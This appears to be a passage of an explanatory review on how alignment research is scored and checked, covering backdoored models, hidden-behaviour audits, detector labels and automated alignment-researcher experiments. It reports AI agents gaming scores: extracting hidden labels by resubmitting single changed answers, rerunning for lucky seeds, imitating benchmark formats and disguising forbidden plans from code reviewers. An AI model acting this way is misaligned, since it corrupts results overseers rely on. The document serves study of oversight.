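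The larger gap is that people need oversight most on questions they can't answer, but if a question has an answer key, people could already answer it in some other way. A method might work on known questions only because wrong answers are easy to spot. In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic published tests of two approaches to this problem. One draws out what a model knows without using labelled answers, and the other trains it on easy questions in the hope that it will do well on hard ones. The researchers built new datasets to imitate the difficulties such methods would probably face in real use. These datasets make the tests more realistic, but they still need answers that somebody knows.

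### Flaws that researchers plant on purpose

Researchers can also create the right answer themselves by training a model to have a flaw and then checking whether an auditing method finds it. In January 2024 Anthropic used this approach to study backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It trained models to secretly act maliciously and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Three months later, its researchers found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

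If an auditor has to name a backdoor's trigger, a program can check the answer almost exactly by running the model with and without the trigger and comparing the results. Many worrying behaviours have no single trigger, however, so someone has to decide whether the auditor's description matches the planted flaw.

The largest recent test has this difficulty. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and wrote down ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any were right.

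The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model writes many varied openings and the audited model continues each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A similar tool makes the audited model write the user's side of the conversation. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When these models wrote user messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did with chat alone.

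The score may count a vague guess as a match, and it doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so an agent with one right guess and nine false accusations gets full marks. Someone auditing a real model would have to work out which of the ten to believe. A tool that shifted models' activations to make them more "honest" caused this kind of confusion, because the models often confessed to flaws they didn't have. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

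The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that develops a flaw by itself, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

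This limits what we can learn from a clean audit. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58 per cent of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is flawed from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If it finds 22 per cent, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Finding a flaw is much more informative, because people can then test the model for it directly.

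*AuditBench* also provides unusually direct evidence on whether a better score means a better result. The full evaluation took 11,648 audits (13 set-ups, 56 models and 16 attempts each), too many to repeat after every small change. The team therefore developed its tools against a faster proxy, which measured whether a tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Several tools that scored well on this proxy didn't help the agent. The agent sometimes ignored a useful tool, and it never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the attempts where it could have. It also sometimes misread good evidence. For example, a tool's reports described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

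### Scores for interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features. Ideally each feature stands for something a person can name, such as legal language. A reconstruction score measures how close the rewritten activations are to the originals. A faithfulness score tests an explanation of a behaviour by switching off the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

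Programs can compute faithfulness and reconstruction scores exactly, but a high score doesn't require understanding. An explanation that lists every part of the network gets a perfect faithfulness score but explains nothing. Reconstruction scores are averages, so rare events hardly affect them. Suppose a feature matters for one word in a million and accounts for a fifth of the activity there. Leaving it out lowers an autoencoder's score by only 0.00002 percentage points, even if the feature triggers a backdoor.

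Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent five tools that read or alter activations. The tools raised its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made it slightly worse than chat alone on models with stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with a few striking exceptions. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, when it could see features related to AI policy, but other tools raised this to 14 or 15.

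On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Because the team used a single published set of autoencoders, we can't tell from their results whether a better reconstruction score would have helped.

### Detectors and the labels they learn from

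A detector looks at a model's output or activations and estimates how likely it is that something is wrong. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

A detector that catches 90 per cent of bad messages and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones has an AUROC of about 0.995 if its scores follow typical bell curves. In a million messages, of which one in 1,000 is bad, it would catch about 900 bad messages and raise about 9,990 false alarms.

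| | Bad messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

Only about 8 per cent of the 10,890 flagged messages are bad. In a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless messages, 99 per cent of the flags would be correct. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the detector classifies 99.0 per cent of the million messages correctly, while a program that never flags anything gets 99.9 per cent.

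The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent for half its flags to be right. A test set with 500 harmless messages is too small to confirm such a low rate, because a detector with a rate five times as high would raise only two or three false alarms.

Labelling errors cause a similar problem. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 1 per cent of the harmless messages among those million as bad. Then 10,990 messages are labelled bad, but only 1,000 of them are. Scored against these labels, a perfect detector would appear to miss 91 per cent of the bad messages, and a detector that had learned the labeller's mistakes would score far better.

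Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, found label errors when they tested a commercial detector on 44 alignment benchmarks. The detector, Jev, is made by TypeSafe AI and returns probabilities instead of text. With one generic question per benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.886. One of the benchmarks is supposed to catch answers that move towards a user's mistaken suggestion, but its official label records only whether the answer is wrong. When Guo and colleagues also gave Jev the correct answer, its AUROC against this label rose from 0.540 to 0.941. Against a label for whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion, the same extra information lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288. Improving a detector against the official label would therefore produce a detector of wrong answers.

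Two more benchmarks had faulty labels, and four others had labels that no detector could have worked out from the text it received. Jev also did better on benchmarks whose labels nobody had validated than on validated ones, with median AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.872. The unvalidated labels came mostly from other language models, so some of the difference may come from Jev making the same mistakes as those models, although the validated benchmarks may also be harder.

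Jev's average probability on a benchmark typically differed from the true share of bad cases by 12.5 percentage points, so a cut-off that suits one benchmark may not suit another. In everyday use nobody knows the true share, which makes the cut-off hard to set.

For some failures, reliable labels may not exist. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers can order a model to lie and label the result, but a detector that recognizes those lies may miss the ones a model tells for its own reasons. Smith and colleagues consider several such workarounds valuable but insufficient alone.

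### Benchmarks that another model grades

Researchers often measure behaviour in open-ended conversation by having a language model grade the transcripts. Anthropic's Petri tool also uses a model to run the conversations. Grading with a model lets researchers score almost anything they can describe, but the check then depends on how one model rates another.

Judges' opinions can differ widely. On a benchmark for whether models decline to answer when they should, Guo and colleagues found that two judges given the same official instructions had an agreement of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other judges are much better. On a set of replies to harmful requests, Jev and the benchmark's usual judge each agreed with human labels at about 0.81. A judge that is reliable for one behaviour may be useless for another, so people have to check it separately for each.

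A program can score a multiple-choice test without a judge, but the test may measure something different from what a judge would. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues wrote 200 questions for each kind of misbehaviour. Each question has exactly one misaligned option, so a program only has to count letters. They used a forecasting system to find and remove harmful examples from ordinary training data, then trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered data added the least misalignment for all four models, with one tie. When they audited one of the models, GPT-4.1, with Petri, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and by 0.13 without it. The margins of error overlapped, so the audit gave much weaker evidence of a real benefit.

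In another experiment, good scores came before a worse result. AI models that learn to cheat on programming tests can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable on those tests can prevent the wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to give a model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such cheating as useful and harmless. The model then passed every test of whether it had absorbed the idea. It agreed when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating.

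Jose and Stastny next trained the model on programming problems that it could cheat on. Its misalignment score was then between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. The earlier tests had measured what the model would say about cheating, which didn't predict how later training would change it. The final scores also came from a language model judge, and the experiment used one base model, but the gap remained when the researchers dropped one of the three evaluations.

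Comparing a score with what happens in real use gives better evidence. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models respond in realistic conversations before release, then compared their rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The predictions were informative, and for behaviours whose frequency had changed by at least half, they were much better than predictions from conversations chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In the simulated conversations, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use. The rate in traditional evaluations was much further from real use, which matters because a model might behave better when it suspects a test.

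The method also worked with public chat data, so outside researchers could use it without OpenAI's private records. But it can only estimate the rate of misbehaviour that a person or program recognizes. It also requires new conversations to resemble past ones, so it gives little information about a rare disaster in a new situation.

### Ranking the scores

The table ranks the scores from most to least suitable for automatic checking. A high rank mainly means that it would be hard for a search to raise the score without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

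| What a program scores | How exact is the check? | Is it cheap? | Does it avoid relying on a similar model? | Does it measure what people want? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that someone has found | Nearly exact, once a person has read the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the claim that the model can fail |
| Oversight on questions with an answer key | Exact, if the key is right | Yes | Yes | Only if the method also works without a key |
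| The rate of a rare behaviour | Exact within sampling error and judge errors | Only for fairly common failures | Often no, because a model decides what counts as harmful | Yes, but only for the prompts tested |
| Planted flaws | Exact for triggers, looser for descriptions | No, a full audit is slow | Often no | Only if real flaws resemble planted ones |
| Detectors scored against labels | As good as the labels | Yes | Often no | Partly, and less when failures are rare |
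| Reconstruction and faithfulness | Exact | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour graded by a model | A matter of opinion | Fairly | No | Partly |

Interpretability scores rank low, even though a program can compute them exactly, because there is little evidence that raising them helps anyone find a flaw. I would worry less about a search that raised them than about one that raised a model-graded score, since AlphaEvolve's search has already exploited language models used as graders.

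The order also depends on the direction of the search. When FunSearch looked for inputs on which the best-fit packing rule does badly, each one it found proved that the rule can do at least that badly. Likewise, each jailbreak an AI system finds is evidence that people can check. By contrast, an AI system that searches for a way to make a model safe has to show that no failures remain, and its score improves whenever the test misses one.

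## What happened when AI agents were set to raise alignment scores?

Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 are the closest trials so far of AlphaEvolve's approach in alignment research. In both, copies of Anthropic's model Claude invented training methods, tested them, and sent the results to a separate program for scoring. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers. In the April experiment they looked for better ways to train a strong model under weak supervision, and in the August experiment they looked for ways to remove ten kinds of misbehaviour.

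### Learning from a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers can imitate this with two models. The weaker one, the teacher, labels training examples and gets many wrong. The stronger one, the student, trains on those labels. If the student only copies its teacher, it will learn the mistakes too, but if it already knows something about the subject, it may do better than its teacher.

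The measure of success is "performance gap recovered". Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, and the student would get 80 per cent if it trained on correct labels. The gap is 20 points. If the student gets 65 per cent after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

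In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a student model about eight times the size of its teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. EleutherAI, a research group, had also tried several changes to weak-to-strong training on a different pair of models, with mostly negative results.

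Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, each in its own sandbox with no access to the correct labels. Each agent thought of methods, wrote the code, trained students, and sent the students' predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. The agents shared findings and code on a forum. After about 800 agent-hours and roughly $18,000, their best score was 0.97.

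Some of the ideas were simple. One method trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and scored 0.68. Another scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the patterns the student found in the data. For instance, it rated a label as more reliable if examples that the student represented similarly had the same label.

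Wen and colleagues tried an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's during development but preferred to let the agents decide what to do next. If a bad setting broke training, evolutionary search registered only a low score and might drop the idea, while an agent could read the training log, fix the setting and try again. They had not tested this at full scale. To keep the agents from all doing the same thing, the team gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

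### How well the April methods transferred

The agents could submit as often as they liked, and every submission was scored on the same test questions, so some of the 0.97 may reflect luck in the best of many attempts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports better evidence from testing two of the methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The settings could be adjusted, but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47, about twice the human baseline, on judging computer code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but did harm on code, because it relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

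The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the method that Wen and colleagues name had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so they apparently never tested the 0.97 method this way. The researchers think they may have failed to draw out what the larger model knew, because they only asked it to choose between A and B in a single word.

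The failed attempt fits Wen and colleagues' observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models, though one failure doesn't show that the methods can't work on large models. Exploiting such features was acceptable for Google's data-centre scheduler, but a weak-supervision method for half-billion-parameter teachers is useful mainly if it also works for human teachers.

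### The hacks in the April experiment

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision, and none of the researchers had predicted how.

On the maths task, the student had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On the coding task, the researchers had mixed solutions from several language models so that no single writing style would stand out. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct code. Agents also ran the code against tests to see whether it was correct.

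Other hacks used the scoring server. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. They kept the model with the luckiest result and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted the hidden labels. Suppose an agent changes only one answer on a 1,000-question test and resubmits. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In the example with a 20-point gap, correcting five answers out of 1,000 would add only 0.025 to the score, but the method doesn't limit how many answers an agent can correct.

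Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Wen and colleagues also made the chat task the target of the search because it was the hardest to hack, and kept maths and code for testing the finished methods. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same hacks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new hacks.

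When AlphaEvolve's search exploited a flaw in a numerical integral, the impossible scores exposed the problem. An agent that runs the code to see whether it works gets a believable score, and its answers are correct. The score measures accuracy, not whether the student learned anything from its teacher. Testing on harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts either, because they also worked on the harder maths and code questions.

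### Ten failures and their benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to train ten alignment failures out of a small open model. Five agents worked on each failure. They tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and another benchmark was hidden from them.

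| Failure | What the model does wrong | What was different about the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | New data, with the user pushing back repeatedly |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in an attack | A new family of attacks |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | The model works as an agent with tools |
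| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | Unseen text games |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
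| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Text games that set points against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

In each round, an agent read the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. After its code passed a review, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator tested the model and returned the scores. Because the agents submitted a model instead of a list of answers, they could no longer extract labels by changing one answer at a time.

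The score for each benchmark is the "safety headroom closed", meaning the method's gain as a share of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. For example, the target model began at 0.577 on one hallucination benchmark, so raising its score to 0.80 would close 0.223 of the remaining 0.423, or 53 per cent.

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore got no credit for a method that left even one benchmark score unchanged.

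A separate test showed that this rule was important. When a team could see its score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom there. On the main experiment's two other benchmarks, the method closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, the negative figure meaning that the model had become worse. Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with three jailbreak benchmarks and one team of eight agents for each. Every team improved the score on its own benchmark, but its winning method made almost no difference on average to scores on benchmarks the team had not seen.

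### The capability check and the code review

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so the evaluator also tested each model on general knowledge, school maths and following precise instructions. It rejected a model if, on any of these tests, the margin of error around the new score lay entirely below the margin around the old one. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the margins were wide enough that a model could lose 11 to 13 points and still pass.

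All ten winning methods used some of this allowance by lowering the score for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12.0 points. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. If every method had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, the probability of ten drops would be about 1 in 1,000. That probability is somewhat higher in practice because some methods were tested on the same target model and shared a starting score. The methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

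The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that the agents' methods preserved general capability. The current version says they "largely" preserved it, and its title no longer includes "Reliably".

Two language-model reviewers read the code before any training began. One, running on Claude Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied good behaviour from Claude or any other stronger model. The other rejected methods whose code didn't match their written description. The evaluator scored only the exact code the reviewers had approved.

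### What the August agents achieved

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the headroom, depending on the failure. The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

The winning method for deception closed 82 per cent of the gap. It recorded the model's answers to neutral questions, then trained the model to give the same answers under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for saying what the user wanted to hear. Some training examples came in pairs that were identical except for a planted statement, which was true in one and false in the other. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't do well by contradicting whatever it was told.

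Since Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they needed another final test. They used the auditing tool Petri, which grades behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The winning methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure, but a better benchmark score didn't always bring a better audit:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
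| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the winning method covered only about 28 per cent of the distance to a perfect audit score of 1, and a middling method did just as well. A method with a barely positive benchmark score left the model worse than no training. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't say whether the benefit levels off. Still, the benchmarks seem better at separating bad methods from decent ones than at finding the best.

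In two longer runs, 12 agents worked for a week on much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. Both runs used Petri for scoring and added a check for whether the model refused harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.02 but failed this check, and the best one that passed got 21.61. The check was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections. Without it, the search would have chosen a model that looked much safer partly because it was less willing to help.

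Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on the same audit that was used to measure this result. The audit covers ten failures, while production training has to deal with many others. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

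### The 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers submitted a written proposal for someone else to implement and never saw a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Under a geometric mean, an idea that improves four benchmarks but not the fifth scores zero, and a person who can't run the idea can't discover this. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

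On deception, the size of the agents' lead depends heavily on the comparison. Six human proposals closed 20 per cent of the headroom on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85 per cent across several runs. But this compares the average human proposal with the agents' best. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Both had the same central idea, which was to train the model to answer a question under pressure as it would without pressure.

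The researchers also gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same survey of human-written research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

Chen and colleagues see this as a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people then refining them. This is attractive because an agent's use of the language model costs about $4 an hour, while a person costs $150.

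### Thirty-nine flagged runs

After the August experiment, a language model read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent of all attempts. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewers. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

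Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 was among the reported methods. These are only the cases that Claude noticed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models.

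### Programs and judges

Some of the August safeguards are ordinary programs, and they worked much as a sound check does. The others depended on Claude's judgement.

| Safeguard | Who or what decides? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden benchmark, stored where the agents can't read it | The operating system | A failure that this benchmark also misses |
| Evaluator that tests the submitted model itself | A program | Lucky reruns |
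| Geometric mean | A program, but language models grade some of the benchmarks | A method that works only on those benchmarks |
| Capability check | A program | Drops of up to 11 to 13 points, and lost skills that nobody tested |
| Ban on scoring unapproved code | A program | Code that should not have been approved |
| Review of the code before training | Claude | A forbidden plan in a convincing disguise |
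| Search for cheating afterwards | Claude | Cheating that leaves no trace in the transcript |
| Petri audit | Claude | Misbehaviour that Claude doesn't provoke or recognize |

The programs in the upper half guarantee fairly narrow things, such as that an agent couldn't read the hidden test data, provided the operating system has no flaw. A score could not enforce the rule against learning from a stronger model, since a model that has copied Claude's good behaviour will do well on every benchmark. Somebody has to read the code to enforce that rule, and here the main code reviewer was the same model as the agents, so they could share mistakes.

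*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about research in which fallible human judgement decides what counts as success. The first version of the August paper replied that in this case "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides. The current version says only that the benchmarks and evaluations were chosen in advance. This is fairer, because a language model chosen in advance as the judge can still be wrong.

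### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest outside evidence comes from Arcadia Impact, which set small teams of Claude agents to work on three of its own alignment tasks and described what happened in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*.

In one run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have taken over the AI safety community, and language models graded it. The agents soon discovered that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they mostly resubmitted identical drafts to get a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. Arcadia's researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring, and supplied a better draft, but the agents went back to resubmitting each time. A second run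 with a different Claude model and no interventions went the same way. The researchers suspect that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged the gaming.

Cheating was harder to spot when the run was going well. On a task about teaching a model made-up concepts, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had done useful work. Arcadia later paused copies of the agents' conversations and asked the agents what they were trying to do. One said it was submitting near-duplicates because the competition counted only its luckiest score.

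The most successful run came about by accident. The agents had to plant a backdoor that would survive further training, and their first attempts got full marks. With no score left to raise, they designed their own harder tests and found a method that passed them. A repeat run went much the same way. This is only one task, but it suggests that the agents could do good research and that the leaderboard was distracting them from it.

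Telling an agent the real goal may not stop it from optimizing for the visible score. A commenter on Arcadia's post described asking Claude to write an image-processing program and telling it explicitly that the true target was a hidden test set. The last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds, each trying to improve the visible score. *Takes on automating alignment*, a commentary on the April experiment, recommends keeping the validation data out of the agents' reach and adding honeypots, which are tempting ways to cheat that researchers set up to see which agents use them.

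## Can safety claims be stated formally and proved?

Some agents in Anthropic's August experiment resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Resubmitting doesn't work with Lean, which rejects an invalid proof every time. It would therefore help if researchers could write a safety claim as a formal statement and let an untrusted AI system search for the proof, as AlphaProof does in mathematics. Researchers can already state and prove some narrow claims about neural networks.

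### A bound on a three-unit network

The most widely studied claim, local robustness, is that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. Suppose a network f gives an image x₀ the correct label. The formal statement is:

For every x, if no entry of x differs from the same entry of x₀ by more than ε, then f gives x the same label as x₀.

Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A verifier is a program that finds a counterexample to a claim or proves that none exists.

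Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
output = h₁ − h₂

It answers "stop sign" if the output is positive. For the input (2, 1), the hidden units are 3 and 1, so the output is 2. Now let each input change by up to 0.6, so that x₁ lies between 1.4 and 2.6 and x₂ between 0.4 and 1.6. There are three ways to find out whether the output stays positive:

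1. Carry ranges through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.8, so h₁ is too. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 2.2, so h₂ is too. The output is therefore at least 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, which proves nothing. The bound is loose because it uses the smallest x₁ for h₁ and the largest x₁ for h₂.
2. Keep formulas in terms of the inputs. Over this range, h₂ is never more than 11/12 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2), a straight line that touches it at both ends. Subtracting that line from x₁ + x₂ leaves x₁/12 + 23x₂/12 − 11/60, which is smallest at (1.4, 0.4), where it equals 0.7. The output is always positive, so the claim is proved.
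3. Split into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is 0 and the output is at least 1.8. The true minimum is 0.8.

All three methods are sound, because none of them gives a lower bound above the true minimum. Only the third is exact, but the number of cases can double with every unit that might be on or off, so fifty such units could give more than a quadrillion cases. Practical verifiers use straight-line bounds first and split into cases only when those fail.

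A sound bound can be too loose to be useful. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a verifier's work between two graphics processors, which required using plain ranges in some places. On their deepest test network, the bounds differed by up to 792 from those computed on a single processor.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the same sizes for these networks:

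| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability test | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a large network is easier to verify when few of its inputs vary. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers, and the test changes each colour value by at most 1/255. They are right on only about 60 per cent of unaltered images. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind *AuditBench*, is about 900,000 times their size.

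Making a network more robust also tends to make it less accurate. One of the 2026 networks classifies 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66.0 per cent. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It found counterexamples for 1,182 and reported that the claim held for the other 1,982. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a tool reports that a claim holds, however, the competition doesn't yet require a proof that an independent program could check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Accepting such a result therefore means trusting the whole verifier, and verifiers are sometimes wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers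 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and a newcomer with a last-minute bug gave 955.

Rounding causes another gap, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers but a deployed network rounds them. Earlier rules allowed for this with a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules mostly fixed this, but whether a counterexample very close to the boundary is valid can still depend on the software that runs the network.

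### Claims about language

One benchmark in the competition uses a small classifier that should recognize when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each question into 30 numbers. The benchmark's creators reworded each question in many ways, drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and asked verifiers to prove that the classifier recognizes every point in the box. The proof covers infinitely many points, but a rewording they missed could fall outside the box.

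Proving something about every possible prompt is much harder. A verifier that can only run the model would have to try them all in the worst case, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026). A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of length ten. A verifier therefore has to use the model's internal structure or restrict the prompts to a set with a simple description. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses internal structure to obtain guarantees for language models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, but each guarantee covers only a bounded neighbourhood of one input.

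### Proofs that use an explanation

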